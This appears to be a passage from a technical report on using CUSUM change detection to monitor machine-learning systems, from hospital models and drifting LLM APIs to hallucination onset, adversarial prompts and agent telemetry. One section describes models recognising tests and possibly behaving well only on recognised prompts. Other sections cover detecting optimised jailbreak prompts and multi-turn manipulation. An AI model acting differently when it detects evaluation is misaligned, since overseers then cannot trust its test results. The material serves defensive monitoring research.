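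*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared an unadjusted chart with six adjusted ones in simulations of a model that predicts hospital readmission. The unadjusted chart was the fastest when risks rose for every patient, partly because doctors' responses to the predictions had already lowered the model's measured performance, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Assigning treatments partly at random, which removes the need to guess how doctors decide, sped up detection only in some cases.

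Monitoring an agent can have the same problem. If a human reviewer blocks the agent's riskiest actions, the error rate among the remaining actions depends on both the agent and the reviewer, so a reviewer who becomes more careful can hide a decline in the agent's performance.

### Charts for subgroups

An overall average can also hide a decline that affects only some patients. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the team trained on EMBED. Its sensitivity was 68 percent overall but only 51 percent for white women aged 80 or over. The team then simulated 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms, adding many more images from women aged 80 or over to the last 100 batches. A CUSUM on overall sensitivity detected the resulting drop quickly, with a few false alarms. The model had not changed, so the CUSUM had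 detected a change in the mix of patients.

Detecting a decline within a subgroup requires a separate chart for that subgroup, and small subgroups provide little data. Women aged 80 and over account for about 4.6 percent of the mammograms in that study. A clinic with 100 exams a day would need about 22 days to collect 100 from this group, so a detection delay of four daily averages would grow from four days to about three months. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, at 0.8 percent, the delay would be nearly a year and a half. The baseline for this second group is also weak, because the dataset has only 67 positive mammograms from it, and Kundu and colleagues warn that their sensitivity estimate for the group may be unreliable.

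In the 2023 simulations by Feng and colleagues, subgroup charts tended to detect a decline faster than an overall chart when it was confined to a subgroup the analyst had named in advance. They tended to be slower when the decline was widespread, because more charts require higher thresholds. An operator deciding whether to chart an agent's coding, email and research tasks separately faces the same trade-off, and a rare type of task may never provide enough data for its own chart.

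## A hosted language model tested with fixed prompts

A hospital can keep one version of a mammography model for years. Most operators of agents have less control because they use a language model that runs on a provider's servers. Their software sends prompts and receives responses through an API (application programming interface). The provider can change the model, the software that runs it or the hardware at any time. Some changes are accidental, such as the three bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025.

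### The Anthropic bugs

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August a routing error began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a longer context window. The error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August.

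The other two bugs began around 25 August and affected how the models chose each token (a word or piece of a word). One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The other, a compiler fault, sometimes excluded the most probable token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

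Anthropic's evaluations did not catch these bugs. The company says the evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The company opened a public incident in the first week of September, about a month after the first bug began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

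A user's exposure to the routing error depended heavily on how their requests reached the model. The error peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Operators should therefore send test prompts by the same route as their real traffic.

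### Changed inputs or a changed model

An operator who charts how often an agent fails on users' requests can't easily tell a bug like these from a change in the requests. The overall failure rate is

Σ π(x) F(x)

where π(x) is the share of requests of type x and F(x) is the chance that the model fails on that type. Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of short requests and 12 percent of long ones. If long requests go from 30 to 60 percent of the total, the failure rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, though the model is the same. A fault in the model could produce the same rise.

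Sending the same prompts repeatedly keeps π fixed, so a lasting change in the failure rate must come from F. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. But as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), those were openly different versions. The approach also takes thousands of queries. It is harder to detect a change in a model that the provider presents as the same one.

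Each test prompt should start a fresh session, with no conversation history or stored notes, so that one response can't influence the next. This removes the main source of correlation in an agent's telemetry. Fresh sessions also matter for faults like the routing error, because that routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. A hundred test prompts in one conversation might all reach a faulty server or all miss it, and would provide little more information than a single prompt. Running each prompt in its own session makes the results closer to independent samples.

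Some dependence between results remains, because prompts sent in the same minute may share a server or a period of heavy load. Spreading them over the day helps. The prompts also differ in difficulty, so their order should be random, and ideally each should have its own baseline. A failure on a prompt that the model has passed 500 times out of 500 is much stronger evidence of a change than a failure on one it usually fails.

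### Variation when nothing has changed

A model's responses to the same prompt vary even when nobody has changed anything, so the simplest test, checking for exactly the same response, fails. Much of the variation is deliberate and comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among probable tokens. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, but Chauvin and colleagues explain that the computed probabilities still fluctuate slightly, because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware.

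Nicholson (2026) measured this variation in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* by sending identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0, prompt slightly reworded | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, through an API | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| llama3.1-8b, run locally | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

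In 30 runs, a value of 0.24 means about seven different answers, and 0.09 means about three. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was new. These figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate how much the substance varies. A score for whether the code runs or the sum is right varies less than the text and is a better input for a chart. The prompts have to stay identical word for word, because swapping in a few synonyms more than doubled the variation (middle column).

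### Comparing two batches of text

When there is no obvious way to score the responses, a statistical test can compare the text itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one batch of responses from a trusted source, such as the published model or the same API at an earlier date, and a second batch from the API as it is now. They measure the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

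(average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

If both batches come from the same distribution, responses are as similar across batches as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, the analyst can shuffle the responses between the two batches many times, recalculating it after each shuffle.

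With 25 prompts, about 10 responses to each, and a 5 percent false positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test detected the mildest quantization, to 16-bit numbers, much less often. It nearly always detected a swap to an unrelated model.

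Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had a different distribution of responses from the published model, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A different distribution does not necessarily mean worse answers, however. On coding problems, the MMD explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

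*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for the same test. Its power to detect quantization in smaller models was below 20 percent, and usually close to 5 percent, which is no better than chance. The paper also found that the same model could look different when it ran on different software, so power and false alarms both depend a good deal on the setup.

A partial rollout makes detection even harder. If only a share a of requests reaches the altered model, the true MMD shrinks to a² times its full value, or 1 percent of it when the share is one request in ten.

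A later method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, needs only one response per prompt from the API. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester compares that response with about 100 from a local copy of the model and records its rank. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The ranks could feed a CUSUM whose baseline is known exactly, which avoids the error of estimating one. But the tester needs a copy of the model, so the method doesn't work for closed models like Claude.

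### Reading the probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which gives far more information than the sampled token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They send a batch of ten such requests to each of two endpoints, or to one endpoint at two times. They then average each token's log-probability within each batch and take the mean absolute difference between the batches. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce, they shuffle the responses between the batches and recompute it.

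The comparison of methods used 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, made by further training, adding noise or deleting some of the models' weights. The costs are for one round of samples every hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
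| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra questions did nearly as well as the log-probabilities, and their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities is their lower cost. Log-probabilities could reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. Their main limitation is access, because only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

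The method's sensitivity is also a weakness, because a harmless software update moves the log-probabilities too, and the test can't distinguish it from a new model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a cheap first check that triggers a more thorough investigation.

### From batches to a running total

All of these methods compare two batches and produce a single result. Repeating such a test indefinitely causes the recurring false alarms that the ARL was meant to control. A test with a 5 percent false positive rate, run every hour on fresh data, gives a false alarm about every 20 hours.

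Chauvin and colleagues used something closer to a sequential method for their own monitoring of 189 endpoints over more than four months. Every hour they compared the last 24 samples with the 24 before. They flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months, none of which was confirmed. Of the providers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

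That threshold suits large, sudden changes. Because the older window follows one day behind the newer one, a change that arrives over several weeks would produce little difference between the two. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as an alternative to explore. A one-sided CUSUM chart of one token's log-probability, sampled hourly, with a fixed baseline, k = 0.5 and h = 5, would detect a shift of one standard deviation in about ten hours and give a false alarm about every 39 days. These figures assume that the samples are independent, which might not be true if the provider moves traffic between types of hardware at different times of day.

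### What a partial rollout does to the delay

Suppose a model normally fails 5 percent of an operator's test prompts, and a bug raises this to 25 percent for the requests it affects. The operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 requests. If the bug affects every request, each failure adds ln(0.25/0.05), or 1.61, to the CUSUM total, and each success subtracts 0.24. The KL divergence is 0.225, so the first-order formula gives a detection delay of ln(10,000)/0.225, or about 41 requests.

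If the bug reaches only a tenth of requests, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25, or 7 percent. The KL divergence drops to 0.0038 and the delay rises to about 2,400 requests. In a chart designed for this case, one failure raises the total by about as much as 16 successes lower it. The change reduces the number of successes per failure from 19 to about 13, so the total climbs, but slowly.

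The first-order formula gives a threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, which is much higher than needed to keep false alarms 10,000 requests apart when shifts are small. The last column below uses Siegmund's approach, adapted to pass-or-fail outcomes. The table includes the two shares from Anthropic's routing error, but the 25 percent failure rate is an assumption.

| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate | Delay by the first-order formula | Delay with the threshold set for 10,000 |
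|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 41 | 28 |
| 16% | 8.2% | 1,010 | 380 |
| 10% | 7% | 2,400 | 710 |
| 0.8% | 5.16% | 345,000 | 6,400 |

With one test prompt a minute, false alarms would come about once a week. The chart would detect a complete failure in half an hour and the 16 percent case in a little over six hours. In the last row, the bug makes alarms only about one and a half times as frequent, so the chart is close to useless for detecting it. A better procedure would hardly help. Over the 24 days before the traffic change, one prompt a minute gives 34,560 results, and the bug would have raised their failure rate by only about 1.4 standard errors.

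Each delay in the last column assumes a chart designed for that row, but the operator has to choose one design in advance. A chart designed for the complete failure would take about 1,800 requests to detect the 10 percent case, instead of 710. One designed for the 10 percent case would take about 53 requests to detect a complete failure, instead of 28. The second chart is the better choice because it detects a complete failure about 25 requests later than the first, but detects the 10 percent case about 1,100 requests sooner.

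A more specific score can help more than any choice of settings, but it is hard to think of the right symptom beforehand. Suppose one normal English response in 10,000 contains a Thai or Chinese character, and a bug raises this to one in 100. An operator who raises an alarm at the first such character gets a false alarm every 10,000 requests on average and detects the bug after about 100 requests. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

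### Faults that fixed prompts miss

Fixed test prompts sent straight to Anthropic's API would have missed three later faults. In April 2026, the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to these faults, which came from changes to its agent products and did not affect the API.

One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Tests run in fresh sessions would have missed this even inside the product, because the fault appeared only in sessions left idle. Catching it would take a scripted conversation with a pause of more than an hour, and each such conversation yields one observation.

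The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop on one of them. If that means three more failures per 100 prompts, a chart with the 5 percent baseline would need about 410 prompts to detect it, provided the prompts included the kind of task affected.

The single-letter test checks only the first token, so it would miss a setting that makes long answers end sooner. A provider could also recognise the repeated query and return stored results, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation, if anyone found out, would outweigh the benefit. A larger and varied set of prompts, some taken from past traffic, is harder for the provider to recognise. If the operator replaces prompts, they should run the old and new sets side by side until the new ones have a baseline,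 because replacing prompts changes the inputs.

### When the model recognises the test

The model may recognise the test too. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about oversight or grading that lies outside its assigned task, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in the model's written thoughts. OpenAI's system card (a technical and safety report) for GPT-6 Astra lists awareness of evaluations among the limits on the model's alignment results.

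Whether a model recognises the test prompts hardly matters for detecting infrastructure faults, because a compiler bug that drops the best token does so either way. It does matter for detecting changes in what a model is inclined to do, such as hiding an error or taking an action that the user has forbidden. A new version could behave well on every prompt it recognises and worse in real work, and the chart would stay flat. If the new version recognises more of the prompts than the old one did, its test scores may also improve and cause a misleading alarm while its ordinary behaviour stays the same.

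Prompts that look like real work reduce the risk, but a question without history, files or tools does not closely resemble an agent's usual work. To detect changes of this kind, the operator also needs telemetry from the agent's real tasks, even though the mix of those tasks keeps changing.

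## Changes within one answer or conversation

Some failures begin and end within a single session. A model may write three accurate sentences and then invent a fact, or lose track of a budget halfway through a long conversation. Running test prompts in fresh sessions makes the results nearly independent, but outputs within a session can't be made independent this way, because the model generates each token from the earlier ones and each turn from the conversation so far. Sessions are also short, which leaves little data for estimating a baseline.

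### The onset of a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model has made up. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the first made-up token as a change-point and asks how many more tokens appear before the alarm. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 answers of about 120 tokens each, and 943 of them contain a hallucination. The hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens, so a detector has to react quickly.

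The detectors use 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. Itkin estimates that the KL divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens is about 3.5. For an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's formula then gives a minimum delay of

ln 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

The real minimum is higher, because the formula treats the tokens as independent. An ARL of 100 tokens is also lenient, since it allows roughly one false alarm per answer. Itkin notes that a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per answer would require an ARL of about 10,000 tokens, which doubles the minimum delay to 2.6.

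### A recurrent network as a learned CUSUM

CUSUM reaches the minimum only if it uses the true distributions of all 33 measurements. Itkin first assumed that the measurements were independent and normally distributed, and the resulting CUSUM took about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination. The alternative is to learn the score from labelled examples.

A recurrent network processes tokens in order and updates an internal memory at each one. Itkin trained such a network to estimate the probability p that the current token is hallucinated. As with other classifiers, its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), can replace the log-likelihood ratio. If the network used only the current token's measurements, the best possible log-odds would equal the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. But its memory also carries evidence from earlier tokens, so the output already behaves somewhat like a running total.

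Itkin tested the network in two ways. One raised an alarm when p passed a threshold. The other put the log-odds through Page's recursion, with an allowance halfway between their averages for faithful and hallucinated tokens. All the detectors in this table had an ARL of 100 tokens:

| Detector | Average delay when it detected the hallucination, tokens | Share of hallucinations detected |
|---|---|---|
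| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The last row has the shortest delay but also the fewest detections, so the delays are not fully comparable. If a missed hallucination counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens.

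Some of the misses were probably premature alarms, because an alarm before the hallucination counts as a miss. When Itkin raised the ARL from 50 to 200 tokens, the recurrent CUSUM detected 32 percent of hallucinations, up from 19 percent. A higher threshold normally reduces detections, but here it also prevented false alarms early in the answer.

Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from a better score for each token. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear one cut it by another 4.5. The remaining difference of 1.9 tokens between that combination and the recurrent CUSUM was within the noise. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes a similar result, in which a monitor that compares only the latest safety score with a calibrated threshold did nearly as well as methods that analyse the whole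 score history. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) presents that monitor, whose score can come from a separate model that checks the output so far.

### How a worse score lengthens the delay

Itkin also derives how much delay an imperfect score adds. Let Y be the score minus the allowance, with a negative average before the change and a positive one after it. There is then a positive number ω for which the average of e^(ωY) before the change is exactly 1. For a high threshold h, the ARL grows as e^(ωh), and the delay is about h divided by the average of Y after the change. Combining the two gives

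delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I, where I = ω × (average of Y after the change)

For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I is the KL divergence, which gives Lorden's formula again. Any other score has a smaller I, unless it is a rescaled or shifted version of the log-likelihood ratio.

If Y is roughly normal with standard deviation σ and its average moves from −m to m, then I = 2m²/σ². For the textbook shift of one standard deviation, m is 0.5 and σ is 1, so I is 0.5. Adding independent noise with the same variance as the data would halve I and double the delay. Multiplying the score by ten would leave I unchanged, because m and σ would both grow tenfold. Recalibrating a model's confidence by rescaling it therefore can't speed up detection.

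Itkin's network had an I of 0.78, compared with the 3.5 available in the measurements. This accounts for an increase in the delay from 1.3 tokens to 5.9. The remaining increase, to the observed 11.5, is harder to calculate because neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.94. The usual correction for autocorrelation predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long, because it assumes that the running total builds up over a period much longer than the correlation lasts. Here the correlation time is about 22 tokens and detection takes about 11. In short sessions, simulation or resampling is therefore safer than a long-run formula.

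### Token entropy and adversarial prompts

CUSUM can also monitor the text that a model receives. Some attackers use software to optimise prompts that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Filters that look for improbable text can miss these prompts because many of them read fluently. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, instead chart how uncertain the model is about the next token as it reads. Their measure is the entropy

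H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the model's probability that the next token is v, and the sum covers its whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2.3 if ten are.

The baseline comes from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of each request. The detector standardises the entropy at each user token as

Z = (H − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

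Here the median is the median of the system prompt's entropies, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is their median distance from it. A few extreme values have little effect on either, and the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The detector then runs a one-sided CUSUM on Z, with k = 0 in the main experiments. The token after the CUSUM's last zero is the estimated start of the adversarial text.

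Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open models with 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 harmless prompts each. They chose harmless prompts that were about as improbable overall as the fluent attacks. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67.

| Detector | F1 across the six models | AUROC across the six models |
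|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on entropy | 0.77–0.85 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Most improbable stretch of text, best window length | 0.74–0.83 | 0.77–0.91 |

On one model, Llama-2-7B, accumulating the entropy gave an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for judging each token alone. Accumulation probably helps more in detecting adversarial text than hallucinations because the adversarial text continues to the end of the prompt, whereas a hallucinated passage soon stops.

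The false alarm rate is too high for blocking prompts automatically. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, the threshold with the best F1 caught 84 percent of attacks but flagged 29 percent of harmless prompts. A more practical use is to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4 percent of them attacks, this cut calls to one such classifier by 42 percent without lowering its F1.

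Setting k to zero is also unusual. If the baseline is correct, the total doesn't tend to fall in harmless text, so a long prompt is more likely than a short one to cause a false alarm. Average F1 was higher still with k = −0.5, which adds half a unit to the total at every token. The benchmark matched prompts by improbability, not length, so some of that gain may come from detecting longer prompts.

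The method did worse on types of attack that Alshaalan and Rodrigues had left out when choosing the threshold. With k = 0, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the window method. This was partly because these tests had three to ten times as many harmless prompts as attacks, so false alarms lowered F1 more. AUROC stayed comparable to the window method's. Alshaalan and Rodrigues state that CUSUM's optimality guarantees do not apply, because successive tokens depend strongly on each other and entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio.

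### A signal that averages zero by construction

*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) shows why a CUSUM chart fails when it tracks the log-probability of each token a model writes against the value the model expected. If the model samples each token from its own probabilities, the average log-probability is exactly −H, where H is the entropy of those probabilities. The sum of log-probability and entropy therefore averages zero whether the answer is right or wrong. When a model is stuck confidently repeating itself, both terms are close to zero, so the chart barely moves.

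Ettifouri and colleagues replaced this signal with a score that combines uncertainty and verbatim repetition. Their initial guess at the score's normal level was too low, so the detector raised an alarm on 93 percent of answers. They then set the level at the 90th percentile of token scores in healthy answers, much as the smartwatch detector based its allowance on a 90th percentile. After that, about 60 percent of alarms were on answers that failed, compared with 38 percent of all answers.

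### Hundred-turn conversations

A conversation has far fewer turns than an answer has tokens. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 100-turn conversations in which they had to keep track of something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact correct answer. When the models had only the full conversation to work from, their accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. When they were given a correct summary of the current state instead, accuracy averaged 65 to 71 percent after turn 20. Stronger models might not fail in this way. Şenol could not use the newer Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it.

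The early collapse left no stable period to use as a baseline. Şenol therefore tested the detectors mainly on conversations with the correct summary, where the only planned change was in the difficulty of the questions. Each model had 18 conversations with such changes and 12 without. Şenol tuned the rules on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy detected a change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma.

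The warm-up was part of the problem. The monitor averaged accuracy over the last 20 turns and discarded the first 20 of these averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In two of the three schedules, the first change came at turn 34. But the warm-up can't explain all of the problem, because in six of each model's conversations the change came after it, at turn 51, and the monitor still missed at least five of Gemma's six.

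In a later audit, Şenol removed the averaging and used turns 1 to 30 of each conversation as a fixed baseline. The new CUSUM detected changes in 13 of 18 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Llama and 15 with Gemma. But it gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 Llama conversations without a change. It gave none in the 12 for GPT-4o-mini, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the thresholds came from that model's conversations. Even if they had come from other data, zero alarms in 12 conversations would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22 percent.

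Charting accuracy also requires the correct answers, which an operator rarely has during real work. Şenol therefore tried measuring whether consecutive steps in the model's reasoning contradict each other. In the audit, this measure detected only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes per model, usually later than the accuracy chart did. When accuracy collapsed in the full-history conversations, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike. A model that has recorded the wrong stock level can reason consistently from it for the rest of the conversation.

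### What the baseline period costs

The chart can't detect a change during the turns used to estimate its baseline. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.4, so the fall is half a standard deviation. With k = 0.25 and an ARL of 938 turns, Siegmund's approximation gives an average detection delay of about 31 turns. In a 100-turn conversation with a 30-turn baseline, the change would have to come between turns 31 and 70 to leave that many turns for detection.

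A shorter baseline makes the accuracy estimate less precise. With 30 turns, its standard error is 0.18 standard deviations, and an error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the ARL from 938 turns to about 150. With 10 turns, the standard error is 0.32, which is more than the allowance, so in about one conversation in five the total would tend to rise from the start even though nothing had changed.

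Şenol's simulations gave similar results. Accuracy in a single conversation had to fall by about 50 percentage points for 80 percent of changes to be detected within 33 turns, but the planned changes lowered it by 10 to 30 points. Averaging six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and averaging 18 reduced it to 10. Averaging helps detect a change that affects many sessions at the same turn, but it can't identify one conversation that has gone wrong.

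### Baselines from other sessions

A monitor can start at the first turn if its baseline comes from earlier sessions. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect users who lead a model towards harmful content over several turns. Its CUSUM subtracts the average risk score in harmless conversations from each turn's score and adds up the differences. The full system also simulates how the conversation might continue. It raised an alarm about one turn before the model complied, and gave false alarms in 6.6 to 8.0 percent of harmless conversations. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) calibrates a CUSUM on 50 normal answers per model to predict when a model is about to start repeating itself.

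The baseline can also depend on position in the session. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) compare each stretch of 64 tokens with stretches at about the same position in reference answers, so the chart doesn't treat ordinary differences between the start and end of an answer as drift. Ettifouri and colleagues set the threshold by counting false alarms rather than from theory, because the stretches overlap and depend on each other. To keep false alarms to about 5 percent of healthy answers, they needed a threshold of 11.4 on one set of maths problems and 47.7 on a harder set, even after recalibrating the reference scores. A borrowed baseline therefore has to come from similar tasks, or a difficult task may look like drift.

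The baseline for each turn also has to come from sessions that went well. If accuracy collapses in every long conversation, as it did in Şenol's full-history tests, the baseline would include the collapse, and a failing session would look normal on the chart. Testers can find this problem before approval by plotting average accuracy against turn number, provided their test conversations are as long as the real ones.

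## An AI agent's steps monitored like sensor channels

An agent's telemetry resembles a smartwatch's record of several sensors. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that splits the telemetry into parallel channels, learns each channel's normal course from healthy runs, and keeps a separate CUSUM for each. This is the closest counterpart to a multichannel wearable monitor, and Dubey reports the monitor's failures in as much detail as its successes.

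### From a step to an alarm

The basic version turns each step into 43 numbers in three channels. The text channel has 32 numbers that summarise which three-letter sequences the output contains. The uncertainty channel has four, which describe how improbable the output tokens were under the model. The action channel has seven, which record the kind of action, the response time, the length of the output and any error.

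For each channel, an echo-state network predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. This is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. At each step it mixes the new numbers into its memory, and a final layer, the readout, turns the memory into a prediction. Dubey fits only the readout, using a form of linear regression on healthy runs. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a recurrent network trained in full.

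The monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs, squares it, and keeps the largest result in the channel. It averages these results over several random networks to get the channel's surprise. It then standardises the surprise to a value z and applies Page's recursion with an allowance κ. Under the maximum CUSUM rule, it raises an alarm when the largest of the three totals passes the threshold. The short run below uses invented numbers, with κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 6. The agent starts repeating the same search at step 4.

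| Step | z: text, uncertainty, action | Totals: text, uncertainty, action | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4, 0.3, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2, −0.7, −0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.4, 2.4 | 0.2, 0, 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.1, −0.1, 2.8 | 0.8, 0, 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.3, 0.2, 3.1 | 0.6, 0, 6.8 | 6.8 |

The action channel triggers the alarm at step 6. A single CUSUM on the average of the three z values would have reached only 2.1 by then, though it could use a lower threshold because averages vary less. Dubey found that the separate totals matter more than the choice of network. A fully trained recurrent network with the same totals did better than the echo-state network.

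Real totals climb far more steeply than those in the table. In Dubey's example runs, the alarm came one step after each injected fault, and the scores spanned twelve orders of magnitude. Squared errors that large can push the total past the threshold in a single step, so on abrupt faults the monitor probably behaves more like a Shewhart chart than it does in the table.

Dubey sets the threshold by recording the highest total in each healthy run and picking a level that only 5 percent of those totals exceed. This controls the share of healthy runs with a false alarm, not the ARL. An operator with 50 healthy runs a day should expect two or three false alarms daily. The threshold suits only runs of similar length, because the totals have more chances to reach it in a longer run.

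### Faults in behaviour and faults in content

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, using three agent frameworks, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 770 of the runs, live agents used real tools. Injecting faults at known steps gave Dubey exact change-points. The monitor's detection rates varied widely across nine collections of runs by real agents:

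| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The lowest detection rates for the last two faults are no better than raising alarms at random at the intended 5 percent rate. An agent that receives the wrong document goes on calling tools and writing fluent text, so the three channels barely change. The monitor showed the same weakness on ATBench, a safety benchmark that other researchers built. It flagged 51 percent of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4 percent of those with inaccurate information.

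Adding a fourth channel that measures the tool results, for instance how little a result resembles the query and whether its data are well formed, raised detection of content faults from 27 to 58 percent and of behavioural faults from 74 to 79 percent. Removing the uncertainty channel left the AUROC unchanged in the four collections where Dubey tried it. An operator therefore seems to lose little if the provider withholds token probabilities, but failing to log tool results makes content faults much harder to detect.

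One researcher did all of this work, using small models and some mock-up tools. Injected faults are also likely to be more distinct than those agents produce on their own.

### Steps left after the fault

Dubey compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual each step is on its own, much as Hotelling's T² does. Over 1,002 runs with injected faults, the monitor detected more faults than the distance did, and its lead grew with the number of steps left after the fault. The lead was 9 percentage points with three steps or fewer, 14 with four to eight, and 40 with nine or more. In two collections of short runs, a version of the distance had the higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.78 in one, and 0.67 against 0.56 in the other).

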